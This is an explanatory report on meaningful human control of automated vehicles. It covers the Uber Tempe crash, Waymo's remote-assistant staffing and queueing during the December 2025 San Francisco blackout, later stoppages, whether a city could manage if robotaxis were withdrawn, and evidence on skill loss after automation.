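Some researchers in the Netherlands have proposed a way to reduce the driver's operating role without giving up human control. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, considered streets that automated cars share with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. They began with the drawbacks of three existing strategies:

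- Cars could imitate human drivers, including their habit of speeding. But engineers would then be deciding which traffic laws to break, which is a decision for legislators.
- People could adapt to the cars, for example by wearing devices that buzz when they step into danger. This would cost them some freedom and privacy.
- Drivers could take over in difficult situations. This brings back the risk of a sudden handover, and drivers lose the free time that automation promised them.

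Mecacci and colleagues suggest deciding whose reasons the whole traffic system should follow at a given moment. For a zebra crossing, they distinguish four levels: pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at level 1, drivers and passengers at level 2, vehicle designers at level 3, and the road authority and lawmakers at level 4. The car serves the lowest level whose aims are compatible with those of all the levels above it.

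When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the car stops for her. It stays stopped even if its passenger wants to drive on, because doing so would break the law. If someone stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, that person loses priority, and the passenger may choose to sound the horn or steer carefully around them. The passenger still cannot run the person over, because the protections set at level 4 still apply.

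On this view, people can control a car that none of them is steering. The road authority's aims apply throughout, and a passenger who does nothing is still in control as long as the car serves his lawful purposes. A driver should take over only where no other option would better satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions.

The rule is difficult to apply because the car must judge people's intentions. A man standing on a crossing may be blocking traffic, or he may be confused or unwell, and the rule treats these cases very differently. Mecacci and colleagues accept that the technical feasibility is an open question, and suggest that street design could help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had similarly argued in 2018 that separate lanes could keep a car under meaningful control even if it could not deal safely with cyclists, because it would never meet any.

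The proposal also doesn't remove political disagreement. Mecacci and colleagues suggest that the system might allow some speeding, for the sake of drivers' freedom, where safety is less at risk. Someone still has to decide which streets qualify, and residents may not agree.

### Measuring control in a driving simulator

Another group at Delft tried to measure meaningful human control with drivers. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 of the university's students and researchers, aged 23 to 36, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The participants drove along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, repeatedly overtaking slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. They could steer but had no pedals.

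Each participant drove once manually and four times with each of two control schemes:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel what the automation was trying to do.
- In traded control, only one of them steered. The automation gave way when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and began to take over again about a second after the driver let go.

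In every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. The driver had to intervene to avoid a crash. After each run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. George and colleagues compared these ratings with reaction times, steering forces and other measurements.

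Drivers reacted faster to the failure under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also used less force on the wheel and kept a slightly longer time margin from the motorcyclist. But the researchers used different signals to detect a driver's response in the two schemes, so part of the difference in reaction time may come from how it was measured. Drivers tended to report more control, safety and trust under shared control, but the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

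The drivers' ratings were a poor guide to what they did. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between a rating and a measurement, and confirmed only one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. The car followed a pre-recorded path and could not have understood anyone, so the feeling of being understood came from how the wheel behaved.

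This matters for any city or company that wants to check human control by asking staff whether they feel in control, because staff may say yes when they aren't. George and colleagues give the same warning and describe their study mainly as a test of a method. The participants were few and young, the automation was simple, and nobody faced real danger. The study also covered only the driver, leaving out designers, regulators and other road users.

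Participants felt responsible under both schemes, and their ratings did not differ significantly. They had been told beforehand that the automation might fail and that they would have to intervene. George and colleagues worry that people will accept responsibility when told they have it, even if the system's design makes it hard for them to act.

### When nobody is to blame, or the wrong person is

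A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. If a machine learns from its surroundings, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so nobody has the knowledge and control that blame normally requires. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, use a later classification that separates four gaps:

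- Culpability: no person can legitimately be blamed for the harm.
- Moral accountability: people become less able to explain their own behaviour to each other.
- Public accountability: residents cannot get an explanation of a decision by a public agency, such as why software refused them a permit.
- Active responsibility: the people who design, run or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

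The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified a different danger, that blame falls on a person who had little control. She called that person's role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Both ideas are relevant to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car hit and killed her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

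The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds. The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not correctly predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking to avoid false alarms. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

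Nobody could have responded to that alert, since drivers in research cited by Calvert and colleagues took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from automation. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and the investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

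The Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for failing to guard against people's tendency to lose attention when automation usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The investigators also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

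Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

Vasquez therefore only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone. She could have acted, she knew it was her job, and it was fair to hold her answerable for looking away. But she did not choose the braking delay, the size of the crew or software that could not recognize people outside crosswalks. The people who made those choices had more time to think than she did, but none of them faced charges, so the criminal case reflected her share of control much better than theirs.

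This danger remains without a safety driver. After a similar crash involving a robotaxi, the nearest human operator might be the remote assistant who last gave the car guidance, and she would have had even less control over it than Vasquez did.

### Would less human control be safer?

One objection is that human control is the wrong thing to protect. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and a person who can grab the wheel may make the car less safe. If machines drive better, insisting on human control may lead to more injuries.

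The objection is strong for steering and braking. Aviation already accepts a version of it. Pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, although they can overrule it in certain situations. The Delft simulator study cannot refute the objection, because its automation was designed to fail and the human was always the better driver.

People who hand over the steering of a taxi fleet can still set its goals, such as whether it should favour quick trips or clear bus lanes. They can also limit its speed, service area and number of cars, or withdraw it from service. These powers remain useful even when the cars drive better than people, because a fleet that drives safely may still block a fire station or leave a district without taxis.

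Other kinds of transport show why a lower accident rate doesn't settle the question. Calvert and colleagues describe a review of what would have happened in 100 shipping accidents if the ships had been autonomous. Groundings would probably have been less frequent, but groundings and fires could have had worse consequences because nobody would have been on board to respond. Calvert and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A faulty sensor triggered an automatic control system that the pilots did not know was installed. The pilots were directly involved in flying but did not understand enough to control the planes effectively.

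A city that can suspend a fleet of autonomous cars can also cause harm by doing so. If the fleet is safer than human drivers and passengers return to ordinary cars, more people may be hurt. This risk is a reason to use the power carefully and to allow partial measures, such as closing one district to the fleet. But it is a weak reason to give up the power, because a later software update could make the cars less safe.

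### What the theory leaves open

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, but the theory leaves open which reasons are relevant. A bus passenger wants a clear lane, a wheelchair user wants the robotaxi to stop at the kerb, and both have a good case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity in current accounts and thought it needed to be resolved to help designers apply them.

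It is also unclear how reliably a system must respond and how well a person must understand it, since neither requirement has a numerical threshold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask whether software would have to recognise moral reasons itself, and whether it would have to detect that its supervisor understands it. Their four properties help to structure a design process, but they do not include a standard that a regulator could use to pass or fail a system. The researchers also acknowledge critics who call the concept of meaningful human control ill-defined, or say that it ignores the conditions in which people operate these systems.

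Tracing requires at least one person who understands the system and is answerable for it, but it sets no limit on how much that person may be answerable for. For a city, this is the most serious omission. The same fleet manager could satisfy the condition for 40 cars or 4,000. With 4,000 cars, she might still understand the software perfectly and accept full responsibility, but have no time to examine most of what the cars do.

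## Remote supervision of robotaxi fleets, and how it becomes overloaded

Nobody can watch thousands of cars at once, so robotaxis request help from remote staff when they meet something difficult. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 people on duty at a time to answer requests from a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. This works well as long as the cars run into trouble separately. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymos ran into the same problem, and some that had stopped delayed an ambulance, two fire crews and several public transport vehicles.

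### What happens when a car requests help

Much of the public detail comes from a Senate inquiry. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies about their remote assistants, whose role the Office of Senator Markey later called important and little understood. The replies came from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and three others. Waymo's letter describes the process in most detail:

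1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane. Its software sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The request goes to a free assistant who has passed the test for that kind of task.
3. The assistant looks at the car's surroundings and the question.
4. The assistant answers. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean. Others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
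5. The car's software compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride across it. If a car stays stuck, the Event Response Team, a more senior group in the United States, can arrange a tow. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, assistants can also see the car's planned next move, so they can judge it.

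Remote assistants take seconds on average to answer a car's request, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. A slow answer does no harm in those cases, but it matters when the car will not move without one. At some junctions with dead traffic lights, Waymo's cars requested confirmation that it was safe to cross, and Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that they waited until an assistant replied. Aurora requires its trucks to reach safety without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway.

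### How Waymo and Tesla differ

Tesla (2026) described its remote staff in a February filing with the same commission and gave Markey a fuller account in a letter dated 26 March. Its operators have more control over the car than Waymo's do.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a request | The car | The car or the passenger |
| What staff may do | Answer questions and suggest a path | Give advice, change the car's path or destination, nudge it a short distance, unlock its doors or restart its systems |
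| Remote driving | None; a tool for creeping onto the shoulder at 2 mph had never left training | A last resort, at no more than 10 mph |
| Where staff work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Staff on duty | About 70 | Not published |
| How often cars request help | Not published | Not published |

If advice fails to free a stuck car, a Tesla operator can drive it out of the way without waiting for a field crew. This helps less when hundreds of cars stop together, because each car then needs one person's full attention and a good video link. Tesla's operators work through a queue of requests, as Waymo's do, so enough simultaneous requests could overload them too.

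None of the seven companies told Markey how often its assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An outsider would need that figure most to judge whether there are enough staff. Waymo and Tesla cited commercial secrecy for withholding some of their answers.

### What 70 assistants for 3,000 cars means

Waymo's figure of 70 covers only the remote staff on duty at a given moment. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night would take about 300 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the 70 include the Event Response Team, so fewer are free for routine requests.

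Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives about 43 cars per assistant, but this is a rough guide to workload. Some of the 3,000 cars are charging or parked at any time, and the number of assistants presumably changes with the hour, since Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Waymo treats the exact ratio as confidential.

China has had far fewer cars per remote operator. Human Progress, a website run by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, says Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars and have since loosened the rule. The figure is second-hand, and the site doesn't name the regulation. At that ratio, 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had.

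Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per remote assistant as proof that the cars handle most driving on their own. It is right that 70 people could not be secretly driving 3,000 cars, but a company with too few staff could report the same ratio as one with reliable cars. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to know how many requests the assistants receive and how long each takes to answer.

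### A worked example of a queue

Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and an assistant needs one minute to answer it. Then 3,000 ÷ 60 = 50 requests arrive per minute. Seventy assistants can answer 70 a minute, so they are busy 50 ÷ 70 = 71% of the time.

That leaves a comfortable margin if the cars need help independently of one another. By chance, some minutes will have 43 requests and others 57, but very few will have 70. Standard queueing formulas suggest that only about one request in 200 would arrive when every assistant was busy.

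Now suppose that each car sends three requests an hour. At first 150 arrive per minute, the assistants answer 70, and the backlog grows by 80 a minute. This growth gradually slows, because a car that is already waiting sends no further requests. If *N* cars are waiting or getting an answer, the other 3,000 − *N* send 3 × (3,000 − *N*) ÷ 60 requests a minute. The backlog stops growing when this equals 70:

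3 × (3,000 − *N*) ÷ 60 = 70, so *N* = 1,600.

About 630 cars would be stuck after 10 minutes and 1,520 after an hour. The number would level off at 1,600, but only because more than half the fleet would then be standing still. At that point, a request would take about 23 minutes from start to finish (1,600 ÷ 70).

| Cars | Requests per car per hour | Requests per minute at first | Result with 70 assistants |
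|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 50 | 71% busy; hardly any car waits |
| 3,000 | 1.4 | 70 | No spare capacity |
| 3,000 | 3 | 150 | Backlog grows by 80 a minute, then levels off at 1,600 cars |
| 6,000 | 1 | 100 | Backlog grows by 30 a minute, then levels off at 1,800 cars |

The last row doubles the fleet without adding staff and assumes that each car still requests help at the same rate. Waymo would object to that assumption, because better software has materially reduced the requests its cars make per mile. If each car's request rate halved as the fleet doubled, the workload would stay the same.

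A daily average can hide an overload. If the 3,000 cars each send one request an hour for 23 hours and three in the remaining hour, the average is 54 requests a minute. At that average the assistants would be busy 77% of the time, but during the peak hour they receive more requests than they can handle.

Cars are also most likely to need help at the same time during the busy hour. Unlike a blocked lane, which may affect one car, a power cut affects every car in the district, and because they all run the same software, they may all request help at once. Human drivers would face the same failed traffic lights, but each would decide what to do without waiting for a remote operator.

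The equation doesn't account for cars blocking one another. A car waiting for help can trap the cars behind it, which may then request help too. In his Stanford CIS post on the San Francisco blackout, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He argued that assistants might have to free a particular car first, which is difficult if they treat every request as separate. If assistants answer 70 requests in the wrong order, they could free far fewer than 70 cars.

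### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), in which the agency also reported on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

- 12:00 pm: Waymo detected the first dead traffic lights. Its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours, by its account.
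- 2:20 pm: The first fire crew reached the substation and found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to spend time moving it.
- About 3 pm: Waymo began returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power.
- About 5 pm: Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and replies slowed.
- 5:14 pm: Dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, and it arrived 40 minutes late.
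- 5:32 pm: Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo blocked one of the later units. A dispatcher trying to have the car moved was still on hold at 5:53.
- 5:55 pm: Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.
- 6 to 8 pm: The city received more reports of stopped robotaxis than at any other time that day.

Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and asked her to get the cars off the road immediately, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

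Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, the company reported three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On 9 January, Waymo claimed confidentiality for its figures on the stops, but it published them voluntarily at the end of the month.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. California's regulators count a stop of this kind when a car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later described the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis, putting it at more than 1,500.

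More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA reported that staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, though Waymo notes that some of these cars were parked out of traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved the car, while the city's records show at least four.

These totals cannot give a failure rate for dark junctions because some of the stops had other causes, including congestion and erratic drivers. The totals also count a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one, and the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

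The city's own figures are also incomplete, in this case because its staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, a stopped Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The agency believes the true number was considerably higher, and says the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

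### A second queue on the emergency line

Emergency dispatchers were waiting in a separate queue, for Waymo's first-responder hotline. Between about 3 and 8 pm they called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Dispatchers handled 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis.

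The scale of the December blackout may have been new, but the city already knew that the hotline could fail. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to it, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The city says that Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

Each queue can lengthen the other. A car waiting for an assistant may block a fire engine, whose crew then needs the hotline to have the car moved. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said the surge in requests had also slowed its replies on the hotline. More assistants would therefore help most if some were reserved for emergency crews.

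### Known causes and guesses

Waymo has confirmed that the main cause was a concentrated rise in requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting at dark junctions until someone replied. The account is credible because it reflects badly on the company and because the worst delays in the city's logs came after 5 pm, when Waymo says the rise began.

The surge cannot explain why the Waymo at the burning substation blocked traffic, because that happened more than two and a half hours before requests rose. The published records do not show whether the car stopped for a different reason or its request went unanswered while the system as a whole was keeping up with requests.

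Other explanations have less support:

- SiliconANGLE (2025) blamed poor connectivity. A power cut could disrupt mobile networks, but Waymo's filing doesn't mention this as a cause.
- Some critics pointed to assistants in the Philippines, and Tesla told the commission that staff based in the country make the connection more reliable. In normal conditions, Waymo's signals take about a quarter of a second to or from its overseas centres, only a tenth of a second longer than for its American ones. That difference cannot account for a wait of several minutes.
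- An expert quoted in Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* guessed that the company had somehow not considered a massive power failure. Waymo had prepared for dark signals, and says its procedure worked in smaller outages. What it had not prepared for was so many at once.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, called it an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This is a judgment about responsibility, but it fits the timeline. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the worked example, with three requests per car per hour, the backlog would have reached 94% of its limit by then.

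Photographs made the problem look somewhat worse than it was. Waymo had told cars to park and wait so that it could return them to depots in groups, and Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown* points out that pictures of these cars circulated alongside pictures of cars stuck in intersections.

Tesla told the commission that its own cars in San Francisco had completed every ride that day. Those cars had human drivers, so their record is little evidence of how a driverless Tesla fleet would have performed. It does show the advantage of having a driver in each car who can decide what to do at a dark junction without waiting for anyone else.

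### Waymo's remedy: fewer confirmations

Waymo could have hired many more assistants, limited the number of cars or reduced the number of requests. Its main technical change reduced the requests. The company said it had introduced the confirmations early on out of caution, and would now refine them to suit a larger fleet. It built a system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests, so that staff can act sooner.

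When a crossing no longer needs a person's approval, it moves from level 5 to level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale, but the fleet's official driving level stays the same. Crossings were delegated further partly because the people checking them were overloaded.

There is a good case for the change. A car waiting in an intersection is a hazard, and the simple rule at a dark signal is to treat the intersection as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars had crossed thousands of dark signals that day. An assistant with a queue of other cars may add little to such a decision, and every routine confirmation delays help for a car facing a more unusual problem, such as a fallen power line.

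Staffing for the worst hour would also be expensive. In the worked example, handling 150 requests a minute would take more than 150 assistants, who would be busy only a third of the time on an ordinary day. If someone at Waymo marks the blackout area, that one considered decision could replace hundreds of hurried ones. People would then control the fleet as a whole instead of individual cars, which may be more effective.

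The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell what the confirmations prevented. Removing the confirmations would be dangerous if assistants regularly stopped cars from pulling out in front of traffic, but would make little difference if they approved 999 crossings in 1,000 and the car would have handled the last one safely anyway. Markey asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo declined to answer. The 7,000 crossings don't resolve the question either, because Waymo has not published how many of them a person approved.

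A second problem is that a faulty rule or a badly drawn blackout area could affect every car in the area, whereas an assistant who wrongly confirms a crossing endangers only the surroundings of one car. The remedy also applies only to power cuts, so it does not help cars that stop because of floods or crowds.

Other measures would protect streets without removing the check. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. A company could also require cars to leave the traffic lane while they wait, much as Smith proposes for the minimal risk condition. Waymo told the March hearing that it was training hotline staff and ranking problems by urgency, but SFCTA reports that the company declined to say when it would be able to respond faster.

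The remedy is probably reasonable for dead traffic lights, provided that Waymo compares crossings with and without confirmation and shows regulators the results. It would be much weaker as a general policy, because a company that removes a check whenever its fleet grows too large for staff to keep up is basing the amount of human oversight on the number of cars rather than the risk of each decision.

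### The stoppages of 2026

The next large stoppage in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026, when traffic jammed the north of the city after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dark traffic signals had little to do with it. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo mentioned only several vehicles.

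SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of Waymos stood behind a disabled one at Lake and Arguello Streets instead of driving around it. Human drivers queued behind them, then slowly realised that the cars were not going to move and overtook them. The simple queue leaves out this kind of chain, in which a single breakdown immobilises cars that have nothing wrong with them.

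Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures. There is no public evidence that remote assistants were overloaded that night. Their advice could not have moved cars whose batteries had run down. Those cars needed tow trucks and roadside crews, which were in short supply.

Flooding led Waymo to pause its robotaxi service across the Bay Area at about 11 am on 18 November. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets and another became disabled on Bayshore Boulevard.

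| Date | What the cars met | What ran short | How the service stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | Dead traffic lights | Remote assistants and hotline staff | Suspension about 55 minutes after the surge began |
| 4 July 2026 | Crowds, closures and gridlock | Battery power and room to move | No general suspension reported |
| 18 November 2026 | Flooded streets | Passable roads | Smaller fleet before the storm, then a pause |

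An earlier correction may have contributed to the Waymo stops in San Francisco in November. In May, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. A car that avoids water more strictly is less likely to strand its passengers in a flood, but more likely to stop in front of one. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through the water, but it is not known whether the new limits caused the stops.

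The company acted earlier as the year went on. In December it suspended the service only after its cars had obstructed emergency crews. By 18 November it was reducing its fleet before the rain arrived. Five days later, with more storms forecast, it paused its Bay Area service at 4 am after several days of talks with the city, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports.

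A precautionary pause is the most reliable way to prevent an overloaded queue, because parked cars don't get stuck in junctions and request help. But it relies on a forecast, and operators can't forecast a substation fire or an earthquake. It also removes the taxis when the weather makes walking and cycling hardest. The November pause began in Thanksgiving week with no announced end date, so anyone who had planned to travel by Waymo had to find another way.

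## Whether a city can take a task back

When Waymo paused its Bay Area service in November 2026, its passengers could still take a bus, a human-driven taxi or their own car. These alternatives may dwindle as people rely more on robotaxis. If they do, a city that wants to take a task back will need people who can still do it and time to bring them in.

The reversibility of a handover depends on three quantities:

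- Time: how long it takes to restore a human service.
- Share: how much of the demand that service can then carry.
- Cost: what the city pays to keep the service ready while machines do the work.

A recovery time means little without the share of service restored. A city might restore 30% of its taxi service by the next morning but need six months to restore 90%. The acceptable time also varies by task, since residents can wait a few weeks for a building permit but not for an ambulance.

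### The power to stop a fleet and the ability to manage without it

US states can order unsafe vehicles off the road, as Smith told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026). California did this to Cruise in 2023. Such an order can remove robotaxis from the streets within a day, but it doesn't provide taxi drivers to replace them.

A city may be practically able to take a task back but lack the legal power to do so. A Californian city with plenty of taxi drivers could manage without robotaxis, but only the state can suspend them. The opposite case is more worrying. If a city depends on a robotaxi fleet, state officials may hesitate to use their legal power to suspend it, even with evidence that it is dangerous, because thousands of people would have no way to get to work.

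### An example: withdrawing 80,000 trips

Suppose people in a city take 100,000 taxi trips a day. Robotaxis provide 80,000 of them, and 1,000 human drivers provide the rest, at 20 trips each. If the state withdraws the robotaxis, the city needs 80,000 ÷ 20 = 4,000 more drivers. The table shows how reserve drivers, public transport and postponed trips change the shortage.

| What is available on the first day | Trips still without a car | Further drivers needed |
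|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 reserve drivers | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Public transport for 30,000 trips | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Public transport for 30,000 trips; passengers postpone 20,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| All of these | 10,000 | 500 |
| Reserve drivers and postponed trips, but no public transport | 40,000 | 2,000 |

The last row matters because an earthquake or a power cut could stop the trains as well as the robotaxis. Postponing trips also helps only briefly, because many of the postponed trips will add to demand later in the week. Some trips, such as those for dialysis, can't wait until the next day.

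Without a reserve, recovery would be slow. If the city could recruit and license 200 drivers a week, each week would add 4,000 trips, or 4% of demand. Human drivers would carry 40% of the original trips after five weeks and all of them after 20. They would also need cars, and they couldn't drive Tesla's Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel.

A reserve could be fairly cheap per trip. Suppose the city pays 1,000 people $2,000 a year each to keep their licences and attend training, and spends $6,000 a year on each of 500 cars that they share in two shifts. The total is $5 million a year, or about 17 cents for each of 29.2 million robotaxi trips. But reserve drivers probably have other jobs, and if only 600 turned up, they would provide 12,000 trips instead of 20,000.

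The difficulty of replacing withdrawn robotaxis rises faster than their share of trips. At a share of 20%, the city would still have 4,000 human drivers, who could cover a withdrawal by each making 25 trips a day instead of 20. At 50% they would each need to make 40, and at 80% they would need to make 100, which is impossible. A city can therefore lose the ability to replace its robotaxis while many human drivers are still working.

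### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The example assumes that reserve drivers can still do the job well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to doubt such assumptions. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a person takes over from the automatic controls when something goes wrong. Her argument runs as follows:

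1. Designers automate the tasks that they know how to automate, and leave the operator with whatever remains.
2. The operator no longer does the routine work, so she loses practice. Her hands become less precise, and she finds it harder to recall knowledge that she seldom uses.
3. The cases that still reach her are rare and difficult. Something has usually gone wrong already, so she needs more skill than before, but has less.
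4. Between these cases she has to watch for faults that hardly ever occur. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.
5. She often cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and considers more factors than she can.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A manager who cuts the training budget because a system rarely fails is therefore making a mistake.

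Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A signal engineer who suddenly has to run a district by hand has had no chance to do this, so she makes her first decisions with very little information. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant were former manual operators, and warned that their successors would not have their skills. A city's first handover may therefore look safer than it is, because its supervisors learned to do the job by hand.

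*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper that draws on earlier studies, so a city cannot use it to estimate how quickly its staff will lose their skills. More recent research gives some idea, though little of it concerns city work.

### Evidence from doctors

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors did worse without AI after getting used to it.

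In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 that the doctors performed without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study had no comparison group, so a change in season or in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

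A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after losing it was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their rate before AI after adjustment for differences between patients.

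Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may be temporary. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

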